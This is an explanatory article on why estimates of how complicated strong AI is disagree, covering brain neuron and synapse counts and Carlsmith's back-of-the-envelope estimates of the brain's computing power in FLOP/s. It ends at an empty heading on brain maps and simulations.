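# How complicated is strong AI? Why there is no agreed estimate, and what brain research contributes

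## What "how complicated" means, and the facts about the brain that estimates start from

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches people at virtually all cognitive tasks. People have tried to put a number on what it would take since at least 1958, when the mathematician John von Neumann estimated that the brain handles about 100 billion (10^11) bits of information per second. Later researchers have counted the brain's operations in other ways, mapped and simulated nervous systems, measured the genome, added up evolution's trial and error, and extrapolated from existing AI systems. Their answers differ by many powers of ten, partly because neuroscientists still understand little about how the brain processes information. They also differ because "how complicated is it?" is at least four questions, and people easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

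When "strong AI" refers to a level of ability, it means the same as artificial general intelligence (AGI) and implies nothing about consciousness, although the philosopher John Searle, who brought the phrase into use in 1980, used it for a claim about minds. Some definitions of AGI demand more than others. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use the term mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, while some expert surveys require machines to outperform humans at every task. They attribute part of the disagreement among forecasters, but only part, to such differences.

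"Cognitive task" also needs a definition. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a long investigation for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) treats a task as a specified relationship between inputs and outputs. One of his examples is to read a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and, within a week, write a review as good as an average peer reviewer's. Another is to read a description of a complex software problem and produce working code within an hour. A system could do both and still fall short of strong AI, which has to cover nearly the whole range of cognitive tasks. For tasks that also require a body, Carlsmith asks what it takes to do the brain's share.

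### Four quantities

Most estimates measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. But computation covers only two of the four things that people mean by the complexity of strong AI.

- Running compute is the number of FLOP per second (FLOP/s) that it takes to operate a finished system.
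- Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into producing a system by machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a program's internal numbers until its outputs are good enough.
- Description length is the size, in bits, of the shortest program or specification that yields the system.
- Search difficulty is how much trial, or how many new ideas, it takes to find a design that works. It has no standard unit.

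Training a system can take far more computation than running it once. ResNet-152, an image classifier from 2015, labels the main object in a photograph. It is an artificial neural network, a program built from layers of simple arithmetic units with adjustable connection strengths. According to figures Carlsmith cites, it uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. At one image per second, it would have to run for about 32 years to use as much computation as its training did.

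A programmer can write the network's structure and training procedure in some hundreds of lines, but the trained network contains roughly 60 million connection strengths. Whether the program or the connection strengths count as the network's description depends on what the description may leave out. The program produces the network only when given more than a million training photographs, so a self-contained description would have to include either the photographs or the connection strengths. The genome raises the same difficulty because it specifies a brain that then learns from its surroundings.

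These figures leave out the work of finding the design. The 10^19 FLOP figure covers one successful training run, but not the failed runs or the years of research before it. Networks with very many layers had been hard to train, and researchers took years to find the remedy used in ResNet, which is to add the input of each block of layers to the block's output. This takes about one line of code and almost no computation.

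The four quantities are connected. Training a system means running it over and over (AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from the company DeepMind, played about five million games against itself), so a system that needs a lot of computation to run will usually need a lot to train. Training is also partly a substitute for ideas because, as Carlsmith points out, it turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. Training compute therefore reflects the part of the search difficulty that remains once somebody has a training method that works, but not the difficulty of finding that method.

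Besides running compute, a computer must supply enough memory and communication speed. A table listing the right output for every possible input would require hardly any arithmetic but an impossible amount of memory. Carlsmith excludes such cases by assuming that memory and communication speed are adequate but not absurdly plentiful. Real projects run into these limits. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store the roughly 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights in his brain simulation, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

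### Neurons, synapses and learning

Many of the estimates start from the brain, the one system that already does everything on the list. A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. Its branches, the dendrites, collect signals from other cells, and a long fibre, the axon, carries its own signal away. The cell's membrane keeps different concentrations of charged atoms, such as sodium and potassium, on its two sides, which produces a voltage. When incoming signals push the voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon.

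At the end of the axon, the spike reaches synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. There it lets calcium into the tip of the axon, which can trigger the release of neurotransmitters, chemicals that drift across a narrow gap and attach to receptors on the next cell. This slightly raises or lowers that cell's voltage, making it more or less likely to fire its own spike. Modellers often summarise the expected size of this voltage change in a single number, the synaptic weight.

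A synapse's weight changes over various timescales, depending on the past activity of the two neurons it connects and on other factors. Neuroscientists call this synaptic plasticity, and most accounts of learning are based on it. Neurons also change how they respond to a given input, and synapses grow and die. A learning rule is a procedure by which experience changes the connections in a brain or an artificial network. Nobody has written down a full learning rule for the brain, as ResNet's designers did for their network.

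Signalling in the brain also involves more than spikes and synapses. Carlsmith lists chemicals that spread through the tissue and influence whole groups of neurons, direct electrical connections between cells, electric fields that may affect neighbouring neurons, and glia, non-neuronal cells that biologists long regarded as support cells but that may take part in processing. Experts disagree about how much of this a computer model could leave out, and estimates of running compute depend heavily on the answer.

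By the standard counts, a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a similar number of other cells. It has somewhere between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, or roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. Scientific American's *The brain, solved* gives the lower total, and Aberlin gives the higher one in *Special Delivery*, a column in the magazine *The Scientist*. Some published totals are products of round numbers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, got 10^14 by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each. Authors have often assumed an average firing rate of five to ten spikes per second, and sometimes a hundred, but Carlsmith thinks many of these rates are too high. The brain uses about 20 watts of power.

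### How well anyone knows the neuron count

The 86 billion figure looks the firmest of these numbers, but it has recently been disputed. Published counts had ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981 before settling on 100 billion around 1991. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel looked for the research behind the 100 billion figure and found none. She recalls in BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?* that everybody assumed somebody else had done the counting, and the number had spread by hearsay.

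Neuron density varies so much across the brain that counting cells in sample slices and scaling up is unreliable. The isotropic fractionator, a method that Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced in 2005, avoids this problem by turning the tissue into a uniform mixture. The blog essay *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026) explains that the researcher cuts the brain into its main parts, dissolves the cell membranes with detergent, which leaves the nuclei intact, and stirs the result until it is uniform. One stain marks every nucleus, and a second marks a protein found in the nuclei of neurons. The researcher counts both in small samples under a microscope to calculate the total for each part. In 2009 the group reported an average of 86.1 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer.

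That average came from four men, a fact central to the objection raised by the Oxford mathematician Alain Goriely. In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), he reconstructed the four values from the published mean, spread and range, and got 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. With only four brains and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, the 95 per cent margin of error on the mean is 3.182 × 8.1/√4, or about 13 billion, so the study supports an average for men between about 73 and 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count he could find, by Lent's group in 2013, used the same technique on five women aged 71 to 84. Their average was 67 billion, with an interval from about 61 to 73 billion that barely touches the interval for men.

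Goriely could not explain the gap. The men's brains were heavier, averaging 1,509 grams against the women's 1,291, and scaling the women's neuron count up in proportion would bring it to 78.6 billion. But among the five women, brain weight had no clear relation to neuron number, and the second-lightest brain had the highest count. Age might also explain the gap, though current evidence points to little loss of cortical neurons in normal ageing, and so might undetected errors in the procedure. He also notes that the marker protein does not occur in every type of neuron, and that the 2009 data are not public.

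Two replies appeared in the same journal, *Brain*, in 2025. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the figure but stressed the difficulty of post-mortem work on human brains and recommended using such estimates with caution. Christopher von Bartheld, a longtime collaborator of Herculano-Houzel, answered that no single number fits every brain and that rough ranges are still worth having, according to *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature*. The difficulty of the work explains why the samples are small, but it does not narrow the interval, and Goriely seems to be right on the statistics. The 2009 count has some independent support. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports results from four Danish brains, obtained by sampling intact tissue, and concludes that the 2009 figure is within the normal range when the cerebellum,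 the densely packed structure at the back of the brain, is left out.

The dispute over the number of neurons matters very little for estimating the complexity of strong AI. The ends of Goriely's range, 61 and 99 billion neurons, differ by a factor of 1.6. The usual synapse counts differ by a factor of ten, and estimates of the brain's running compute differ by far more.

### Enough and necessary

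Even if all the counts were exact, they would describe only one working example, which shows that some amount is enough but not that less would fail. Carlsmith explains this with someone who wants to build a bridge across a river, wonders whether they have enough bricks, and knows of only one such bridge, an old one. If the old bridge is brick and they count 100,000 bricks in it, they know that 100,000 will do. They cannot tell how much lower the minimum might be, because they have studied one bridge and have not worked out the limits of bridge-building.

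The brain does not perform floating-point operations, so every estimate in FLOP/s depends on a judgement about how many of them would replace a spike, a synapse or a patch of tissue. If that judgement is wrong, even the claim that a given amount of compute would be enough to match the brain could be false. The estimate also depends on what the equivalence is for. Carlsmith points out that the brain's "FLOP/s equivalent" could mean the compute needed to match its performance by any means, by brain-like means, or with a system that some realistic training process could find, and these could be very different numbers.

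An upper bound based on a single example can be loose. For instance, 10^19 FLOP of training was enough for ResNet-152 to reach its level of accuracy, but the training compute that vision models need has since fallen. The brain could give a tighter bound for some tasks. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to perform at least some tasks with close to maximal efficiency while using most of its resources. If so, the brain's compute would be near the true minimum for a system that had to match people at everything. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim, which remains a conjecture.

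The same caution applies to each of the four quantities, and each method of estimation addresses only some of them. Genome size bears on description length, and evolutionary history bears on search difficulty. Biological anchors are quantities from biology that forecasters use to guess how much compute it would take to train strong AI. Existing AI systems give direct figures for both training and running compute, but only for what those systems can do. Brain maps and simulations bear on how much information and running compute it would take to copy a brain, which is only one way of matching its abilities. Counting the brain's operations, the oldest approach, addresses only running compute.

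## Estimating the brain's computing power

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four ways of estimating the brain's computing power in FLOP/s. The first is to count the brain's working parts and assign each a number of FLOP. The second is to take a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, measure how much computation they use to do it, and scale up. The third is to use physics and the brain's energy supply, which might set an upper limit. The fourth is to look at how fast the brain moves information around, which might indicate how much computing it does. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, a shorter account of the same work, Carlsmith (2020) puts most weight on counting parts and describes all the results as back-of-the-envelope calculations.

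### Counting events at synapses

The count depends on an idea about what a model can ignore. Whatever happens inside a cell, it can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can skip the rest of the cell's chemistry. Most of the signals that neuroscientists study pass through synapses, so the core of the estimate is one multiplication:

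FLOP/s = number of synapses × average firing rate × FLOP per spike arriving at a synapse

Multiplying 10^14 synapses by 0.1 spikes per second and 1 FLOP per arriving spike gives an estimate of 10^13 FLOP/s. With 10^15 synapses, 1 spike per second and 100 FLOP per arriving spike, the estimate is 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith's firing rates look low, since some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second and the experts he spoke to tended to assume averages of 1 to 10. He chose lower rates mainly because spikes use energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, and that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recording methods may also favour active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that electrodes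 tend to miss them. If the true average were 10 spikes per second, the top of the range would rise to 10^18.

The figure of 1 FLOP per spike assumes the simplest model of a synapse, in which an arriving spike adds the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage. This takes a single addition, which need not be precise. Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse's strength carries at least 4.7 bits of information, while a standard FLOP works on 32-bit numbers. The figure of 100 FLOP allows for processes that the simple model omits. For instance, channels in the receiving cell open and close over some milliseconds after a spike, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for this. Synapses are also unreliable, and some release their neurotransmitter on fewer than one spike in ten. Most models omit this randomness. Carlsmith doubts that including it would take much more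 computation, though the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him that the brain might manipulate it in complicated ways.

The formula also counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, a less obvious assumption that matters more than the others. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, that means 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, even without any added biological detail. This choice of what to count can therefore change the estimate by three or four powers of ten.

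The model also has to compute when each neuron fires. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a model may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second or more, so this can take as much computing power as the synapses do. The simplest rule used in artificial networks, applied every 10 milliseconds to 10^11 neurons, takes about 10^13 FLOP/s. Izhikevich's model reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons and takes 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the flow of charged atoms through the neuron's membrane, takes about 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than the brain's abilities require, and suspects that most computational neuroscientists with a view would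 agree.

### Why agreement between estimates proves little

Many people have estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying synapse counts by firing rates, from the computer scientist Ralph Merkle in 1989 to the physicist Max Tegmark in 2017. Their answers run from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith points out that these estimates differ mostly in the synapse counts and firing rates they use, and hardly at all in method. Their overlap is therefore weak evidence that they are right, because if counting spikes at synapses is the wrong way to measure what a brain computes, all of them are wrong. Carlsmith's own range has a milder form of the same problem. He started from 1 FLOP per arriving spike and considered what an extra factor of 10 or 100 would cover, rather than estimating synapses, firing decisions and learning separately and finding that the results matched.

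Estimates vary widely depending on what people count. Sarpeshkar added learning and firing decisions to his 40 FLOP and got at least 6×10^16. In 2005 Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per spike for interactions within dendrites and got 10^19. In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers treated each neuron as a small artificial network and got 10^21. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford, estimated the computing power needed for a brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the brain's internal workings, at several levels of detail.

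| Estimate | What it counts | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Simple synapse counts, 1989–2017 | One unit of computing per arriving spike | 10^12 to 10^17 |
| Carlsmith | 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Sarpeshkar | Synaptic currents, learning and firing decisions | at least 6×10^16 |
| Kurzweil | 1,000 calculations per arriving spike | 10^19 |
| Dettmers | Dendrites and other mechanisms within the neuron | 10^21 |
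| Sandberg and Bostrom | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Individual spiking neurons | 10^18 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | The cell's chemistry (the "metabolome") | 10^25 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

The units differ slightly from row to row, and some of the figures are rough even for this subject. For example, Sandberg and Bostrom's inputs for spiking neurons seem to multiply out to 10^19, not 10^18. More importantly, the rows give the computing power needed to simulate the brain at different levels of detail. The figure of 10^43 FLOP/s is for following every molecule, which nobody claims is necessary for thinking. Following every molecule in a glass of water would take a similarly enormous amount of computing power. The useful question is which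 row is the first with enough detail. Participants at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation seemed to favor a level somewhere between spiking neurons and the metabolome, but those rows are seven powers of ten apart, and people who attend such a workshop are not a random sample.

Nearly all of Dettmers's figure comes from the cerebellum, which holds about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons. Some of the very few people born without a cerebellum reportedly have only mildly affected intelligence, although others have severe difficulties. The cerebellum accounts for only about a tenth of the brain's mass, and some tasks, such as surgery, probably depend on it, so Carlsmith does not conclude that estimates of the brain's computing can be cut by 80 per cent. Still, these cases are hard to reconcile with an estimate that puts almost all of that computing in the cerebellum.

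Counting parts can also greatly overestimate the computing power of a machine we understand. The V100, a graphics chip made by Nvidia, has about 2×10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. An engineer who didn't know how it worked and counted 1 FLOP per transistor per cycle would estimate 2×10^19 FLOP/s. The chip delivers about 10^14, which is 200,000 times less, because each arithmetic operation takes many transistors. Something similar could be true of neurons. Recordings suggest that about ten variables can often summarise the joint activity of a few thousand neighbouring neurons, and the neuroscientist Markus Meister thinks the brain uses large numbers of noisy cells to represent a single quantity. A computer, whose parts are reliable, could store that quantity once. Carlsmith says he would have looked into this topic next, and it seems the most promising route to an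 estimate far below 10^13. But the chip comparison does not prove that the brain estimates are too high, because choosing the wrong level of description can also leave out something essential.

### How complicated one neuron is

The strongest evidence for a much higher figure concerns dendrites, which can produce spikes of their own. The simplest models treat them as passive cables that carry inputs to the cell body. One set of recordings from live animals found dendritic spikes five to ten times as often as spikes in the cell body.

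David Beniaguev and colleagues fed random synaptic inputs to a detailed simulation of one large cortical neuron, a layer 5 pyramidal cell, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. In the 2020 preprint that Carlsmith discusses, a good fit required a network with seven layers and 128 channels per layer. It accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in voltage and predicted the timing of spikes almost perfectly. In the version published in *Neuron* in 2021, the required depth was five to eight layers. When the team removed the simulated neuron's NMDA receptors, which have unusually long-lasting effects on the cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. So the difficulty of predicting the neuron seems to come largely from those receptors rather than from biological detail in general.

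The seven-layer network needs about 10 million multiply-and-add steps to simulate each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 2×10^10 FLOP/s. For a brain of 10^11 neurons, that comes to 2×10^21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

There are several reasons to doubt this number. The network was large enough to imitate the cell, but Beniaguev's team themselves expected that a smaller one would do. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues confirmed this by matching the same simulated cell with a purpose-built model, the ELM neuron, which has fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers where the deep network had millions. If the computation shrank in the same proportion, the figure for the whole brain would drop to about 10^18. The network was also held to a very strict target, and nobody knows whether the brain's abilities depend on the exact voltage of each cell in each millisecond.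 Average firing rates are enough for many experiments in neuroscience.

It also doesn't follow that a neuron can do whatever a seven-layer network can do, just as a hurricane cannot do a supercomputer's work even though predicting it takes a supercomputer. Beniaguev's team proposed testing this directly by teaching a living pyramidal cell a task that such a network can learn, like telling handwritten digits apart. Success would be striking evidence for the higher figures, but Christiano told Carlsmith that he was very sceptical it would work.

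Other modelling suggests that neurons are simpler. Poirazi and colleagues found in 2003 that a two-layer network explained 94 per cent of the variation in a detailed model of a pyramidal cell, compared with 82 per cent for a one-layer network. Ujfalussy and colleagues got above 90 per cent in 2018 with a single nonlinear step, using inputs meant to resemble those in a living brain. The weakness of all these studies, including Beniaguev's, is that they compare one model with another. No one can yet record all the input to a real neuron's synapses during normal behaviour, so nobody knows how accurate the detailed simulations are.

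Carlsmith credits another argument, based on the shape of the cell, to Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, at 1 FLOP each, and passes the total through one nonlinear step that takes 10 FLOP, for 1,010 FLOP in all. Now give it ten dendritic branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own nonlinear step before the cell body combines the results. The total is 1,120 FLOP, only about 11 per cent more, although the neuron can now do more interesting things. Because dendrites branch like a tree, the nonlinear steps can never outnumber the inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

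This works well if the model updates all its inputs at every time step. It works much less well with the method behind the 10^13 figure, which counts computation only for spikes that arrive. A neuron with 1,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second, gets on average one spike per millisecond. If its dendrites need 100 nonlinear steps in that same millisecond, they will account for most of the computation. Carlsmith acknowledges this, and he regards dendrites as probably the largest uncertainty in how much computation firing decisions require.

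### Learning, glia and slower signals

A brain that could not learn would fail at many of the tasks on the list, so the estimate has to include the computation needed to change connections as well as to use them. Since nobody knows the brain's learning rule, Carlsmith looked at how much computation known rules require. Hebbian rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard method in machine learning, calculates how a small change in each connection would affect the error, and roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. A model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several interacting variables so that new memories do not wipe out old ones, and might multiply the computation by 2 to 30. More elaborate methods would require far more computation,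 but he found no one who thought the brain used them.

Many of the physical changes are also slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 per cent of dendritic spines, the small bumps that carry most of the synapses in question, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Even a calculation that takes many FLOP adds little if it happens that rarely. Carlsmith estimates 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike for learning, the same as for ordinary transmission, so his overall range does not change. The argument from slowness is incomplete, however, because a synapse that changes once a day may still have to track something every few milliseconds to determine when to change. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain might be tuning its ion channels too, which far outnumber synapses.

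Other kinds of signalling affect the estimate only by the computation they would add to what synapses and learning already require. A mechanism can be essential to the brain and still take little computation to model. Neuropeptides, for example, are one group of the chemicals that alter how whole populations of neurons respond. They clearly affect behaviour, but they spread slowly, reach many cells at once, and are released rarely. It may take about 400 spikes for a nerve ending to release a single packet. Modelling one signal that reaches many cells takes fewer calculations than modelling thousands of separate signals.

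Glia are harder to dismiss. In zebrafish, glial cells called astrocytes add up evidence that the animal's efforts are failing and then make it change its behaviour. Astrocytes can respond to the activity of a single synapse, sometimes in little more than a tenth of a second. But glia are only about as numerous as neurons, so if each took as much computation to model as a neuron, including them would at most double the total. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses only 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron, so it would be surprising if glia did most of the brain's computing.

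Direct electrical connections between cells are the least certain item. They seem to be much rarer than chemical synapses, but they pass signals continuously, so a model might have to update them every millisecond, while a chemical synapse needs updating only about once a second. In that case, they would have to be a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses to require no more computation in total. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists treat them as secondary, though he admits that this could reflect what their instruments can detect.

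### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

One way to estimate the brain's computing power without modelling its mechanism is to work out how much computation a computer would need to do the same task. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this for the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye that processes an image before sending it down about a million nerve fibres. He assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, and he knew from his own work on robot vision that each detection takes a computer about 100 calculations. At ten detections per second for each fibre, matching the retina takes 10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 calculations per second. He scaled this up by the size of the brain relative to the retina and got about 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

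The retina does more than Moravec allowed for, such as anticipating where a moving object will be, signaling when an expected flash fails to appear, and adjusting to enormous changes in brightness. Neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells in response to natural images require far more computation than his edge detectors. Carlsmith used two of these networks, one based on salamander cells and one on primate cells, to estimate 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina. These figures are very uncertain. The salamander network uses about 2×10^10 FLOP to predict one second of firing, nearly all of it to process the image, so predicting more cells adds almost no computation. The estimate per cell is therefore 2×10^9 FLOP/s if the total is divided among ten cells, but about 10^7 if it is divided among 2,500. Carlsmith chose 2,500 but said he did not have a clear idea of the right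 number.

Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain adds another factor of up to a thousand in uncertainty. The brain has roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses, and the ratios for mass and energy use fall in between. With this scaling, Moravec's figure becomes 10^12 to 10^15, and the network figures become 10^16 to 10^20. These estimates may be too low, because the retina is more specialised than most of the brain, probably learns less, and sends signals almost entirely in one direction. Moravec thought they might instead be too high, because sight matters so much to survival that evolution may have packed more computing into the retina than into ordinary brain tissue. Nobody has shown which of these effects is larger.

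The visual cortex is more like the tissue of interest, but its function is much less clear. Image classifiers perform one of its tasks, and their internal activity predicts that of its neurons fairly well. EfficientNet-B2, a fairly efficient classifier, needs about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, which makes 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith then estimates how much of the brain is busy with this task and how much more computing the classifier would need to match a person. In his middle case, the task uses 1 per cent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, and human-level performance needs 100 times as much computing as EfficientNet-B2. Dividing 10^10 × 100 by 0.001 or 0.0001 gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. His extreme cases give 10^13 and 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

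He calls the two inputs "very made-up", so the match with his synapse count does not amount to a second measurement. The calculation is more useful for showing what a very high estimate assumes. An estimate well above 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain requires assuming that the classifier has only about a thousandth of the computing needed to match 1 per cent of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. That is possible, but people who favour very high figures should explain why they accept it.

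### What physics allows on 20 watts

A ceiling would be worth more than another estimate, and physics seems to offer one. Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, states that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to

1.38×10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3×10^-21 joules.

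A brain running on 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, can therefore erase at most 20 / (3×10^-21), or roughly 7×10^21, bits per second.

Published versions of the calculation disagree. Sandberg's 2016 figure is 1.6×10^22, more than twice as high, because he divided by 1.3×10^-21 joules. That is kT multiplied by the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm, so a simple slip may explain the difference. The estimates also differ in how they convert bits into FLOP. If each FLOP erased only one bit, the ceiling would be Carlsmith's 7×10^21 FLOP/s. If each FLOP were an operation on 8-bit numbers that erased about eight bits, the ceiling would be 10^21. Today's digital multipliers erase hundreds of bits in intermediate steps, which lowers the ceiling to about 10^19.

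None of these is a strict limit on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, and a computation can in theory be arranged so that it erases hardly any. If the brain worked like that, it could do a great deal of computing on very little energy, and a conventional computer might need far more than 10^21 FLOP/s to match it. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the brain is nowhere near this efficient. Cells are warm, wet and noisy, and they use large amounts of energy on each signal. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that neurons and synapses use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum for each bit they handle. Dividing 7×10^21 by those factors gives 7×10^13 to 7×10^16 bits per second. This range is in the same region as the synapse count, although a bit is not a FLOP.

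Some researchers doubt that the brain wastes so much energy. Biology can get close to the physical limit, and the machinery that builds proteins uses only about ten times the Landauer minimum per step. Levy and colleagues argued in 2014 that the comparison changes when the energy used for communication is included. A more ambitious version of that argument treats every nanometre of wire as a device that needs at least about 10^-19 joules to pass on a bit reliably. The brain has something like 10^9 metres of axons and dendrites, or 10^18 nanometres. If each nanometre passes on 10 bits per second, the minimum power would be 10^18 × 10 × 10^-19, or 1 watt. The brain's power use would then be within about a factor of 20 of the physical minimum for wiring of that length.

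The weak point of the argument is the supposed minimum of 10^-19 joules to send one bit one nanometre along a wire. Ordinary copper network cable carries 10 billion bits per second in each direction over 100 metres, using 2 to 5 watts at each end, which is 20 to 50 times less energy per bit per nanometre. The figure therefore cannot be a physical limit for wires in general, though it may be a fair description of very thin ones. The argument also takes the brain's wiring as given, but a better design might need less of it.

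In any case, energy efficiency bears only indirectly on how much computing strong AI needs. If the brain used as little energy as physics permits, nobody could perform the same operations on much less power, but the tasks might not require those operations. Strong AI also may not need to match the brain's efficiency, since a data centre can draw a million times as much power as a brain.

### How fast the brain moves information

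Carlsmith gives the least attention to the communication method, which uses the amount of data the brain moves to guess how much it computes. The reasoning is that a well-designed machine balances the two, because processors that wait for data are wasted, and so are wires that can carry more data than the processors can use.

Christiano roughly compared communication within the brain with communication within a V100 chip and thought the chip was equal or better, which would suggest that the brain performs 10^14 FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, based its estimate on a standard test of how quickly supercomputers can follow links through a large random network. It counted each spike at a synapse as one link followed and estimated that the brain follows 2×10^13 to 6×10^14 links per second. Eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP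 per link. At the same ratio, the brain would perform 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

The two answers differ by a factor of at least 100, and Carlsmith did not vet either. The ratio in the AI Impacts estimate reflects what engineers chose to build for customers who wanted a lot of arithmetic, and there is no obvious reason why evolution would have produced the same ratio. The estimate also starts from the number of spikes arriving at synapses, so it partly repeats the earlier count in different units.

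### Carlsmith's answer and the experts' starting points

Carlsmith thinks that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for a computer to match the human brain's abilities, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times as much, at under 10 per cent. He found the reasons for going below his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s more convincing than the reasons for going above it, but he notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than to show that it is necessary.

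Carlsmith trained in philosophy, so his judgement is an outsider's, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower requirements. He noticed that they started from opposite defaults. Some, like Meister, begin with simple models that have had some success and want a good reason to add anything, while others begin with the full complexity of the cell and want proof before leaving anything out. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating a worm's nervous system, argued that under this much uncertainty one should plan for the worst case. Neither side can give the other the evidence it wants, because in most of the brain nobody knows what a given circuit does, so nobody can check whether a simplified version still does it.

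This largely explains why well-informed people can look at the same synapses and reach estimates that differ by a factor of a million. The best evidence for simple models comes from circuits like those in the retina, and it is unclear whether these are simple or merely easy to study. Researchers who favour detailed models can point to a great deal of molecular machinery, but to few tasks shown to depend on it. Carlsmith replies that being unable to rule out a high figure justifies a wide range but does not make the high figure the best guess, which seems fair. It is also reasonable to think, as De Schutter does, that studying the detail is how researchers find out what they can safely leave out. A researcher can hold that view and still bet that most of the detail will turn out not to matter.

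### What a figure in FLOP/s leaves out

If 10^15 FLOP/s is about right, computing speed stopped being an obstacle some time ago. In 2020 a V100 GPU delivered up to 10^14 FLOP/s for about $10,000, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, reached 4×10^17.

Matching the brain's memory could take far more hardware than matching its processing speed. At 4.7 bits each, 10^14 synapses would hold about 60 terabytes. Ten V100s would supply 10^15 FLOP/s, but storing 60 terabytes would take almost 2,000 of them, at 32 gigabytes each. With 10^15 synapses, it would take more than 18,000. The brain may well store information redundantly, in which case a program could need less memory, but that remains an open question.

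A conventional computer also has to move its stored weights from memory to the processor each time it needs them, which can take more time and energy than the calculation itself. A synapse stores its weight and applies it in the same place. Special chips that combine memory and processing would reduce the time and energy spent moving data. Carlsmith assumes away this extra time and energy in his estimates, so they can't tell us which actual machine could match a brain.

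Moravec and Kurzweil, who did most to popularise comparisons between brains and computers, used them to forecast when machines would catch up with people. Both knew that a fast computer could not think without the right software. Moravec nevertheless argued in the 1990s that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI", meaning that the programs would come once the machines were fast enough. Counting synapses cannot support this claim, because it is about how hard it is to find the right programs.

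## What brain maps and simulations have achieved

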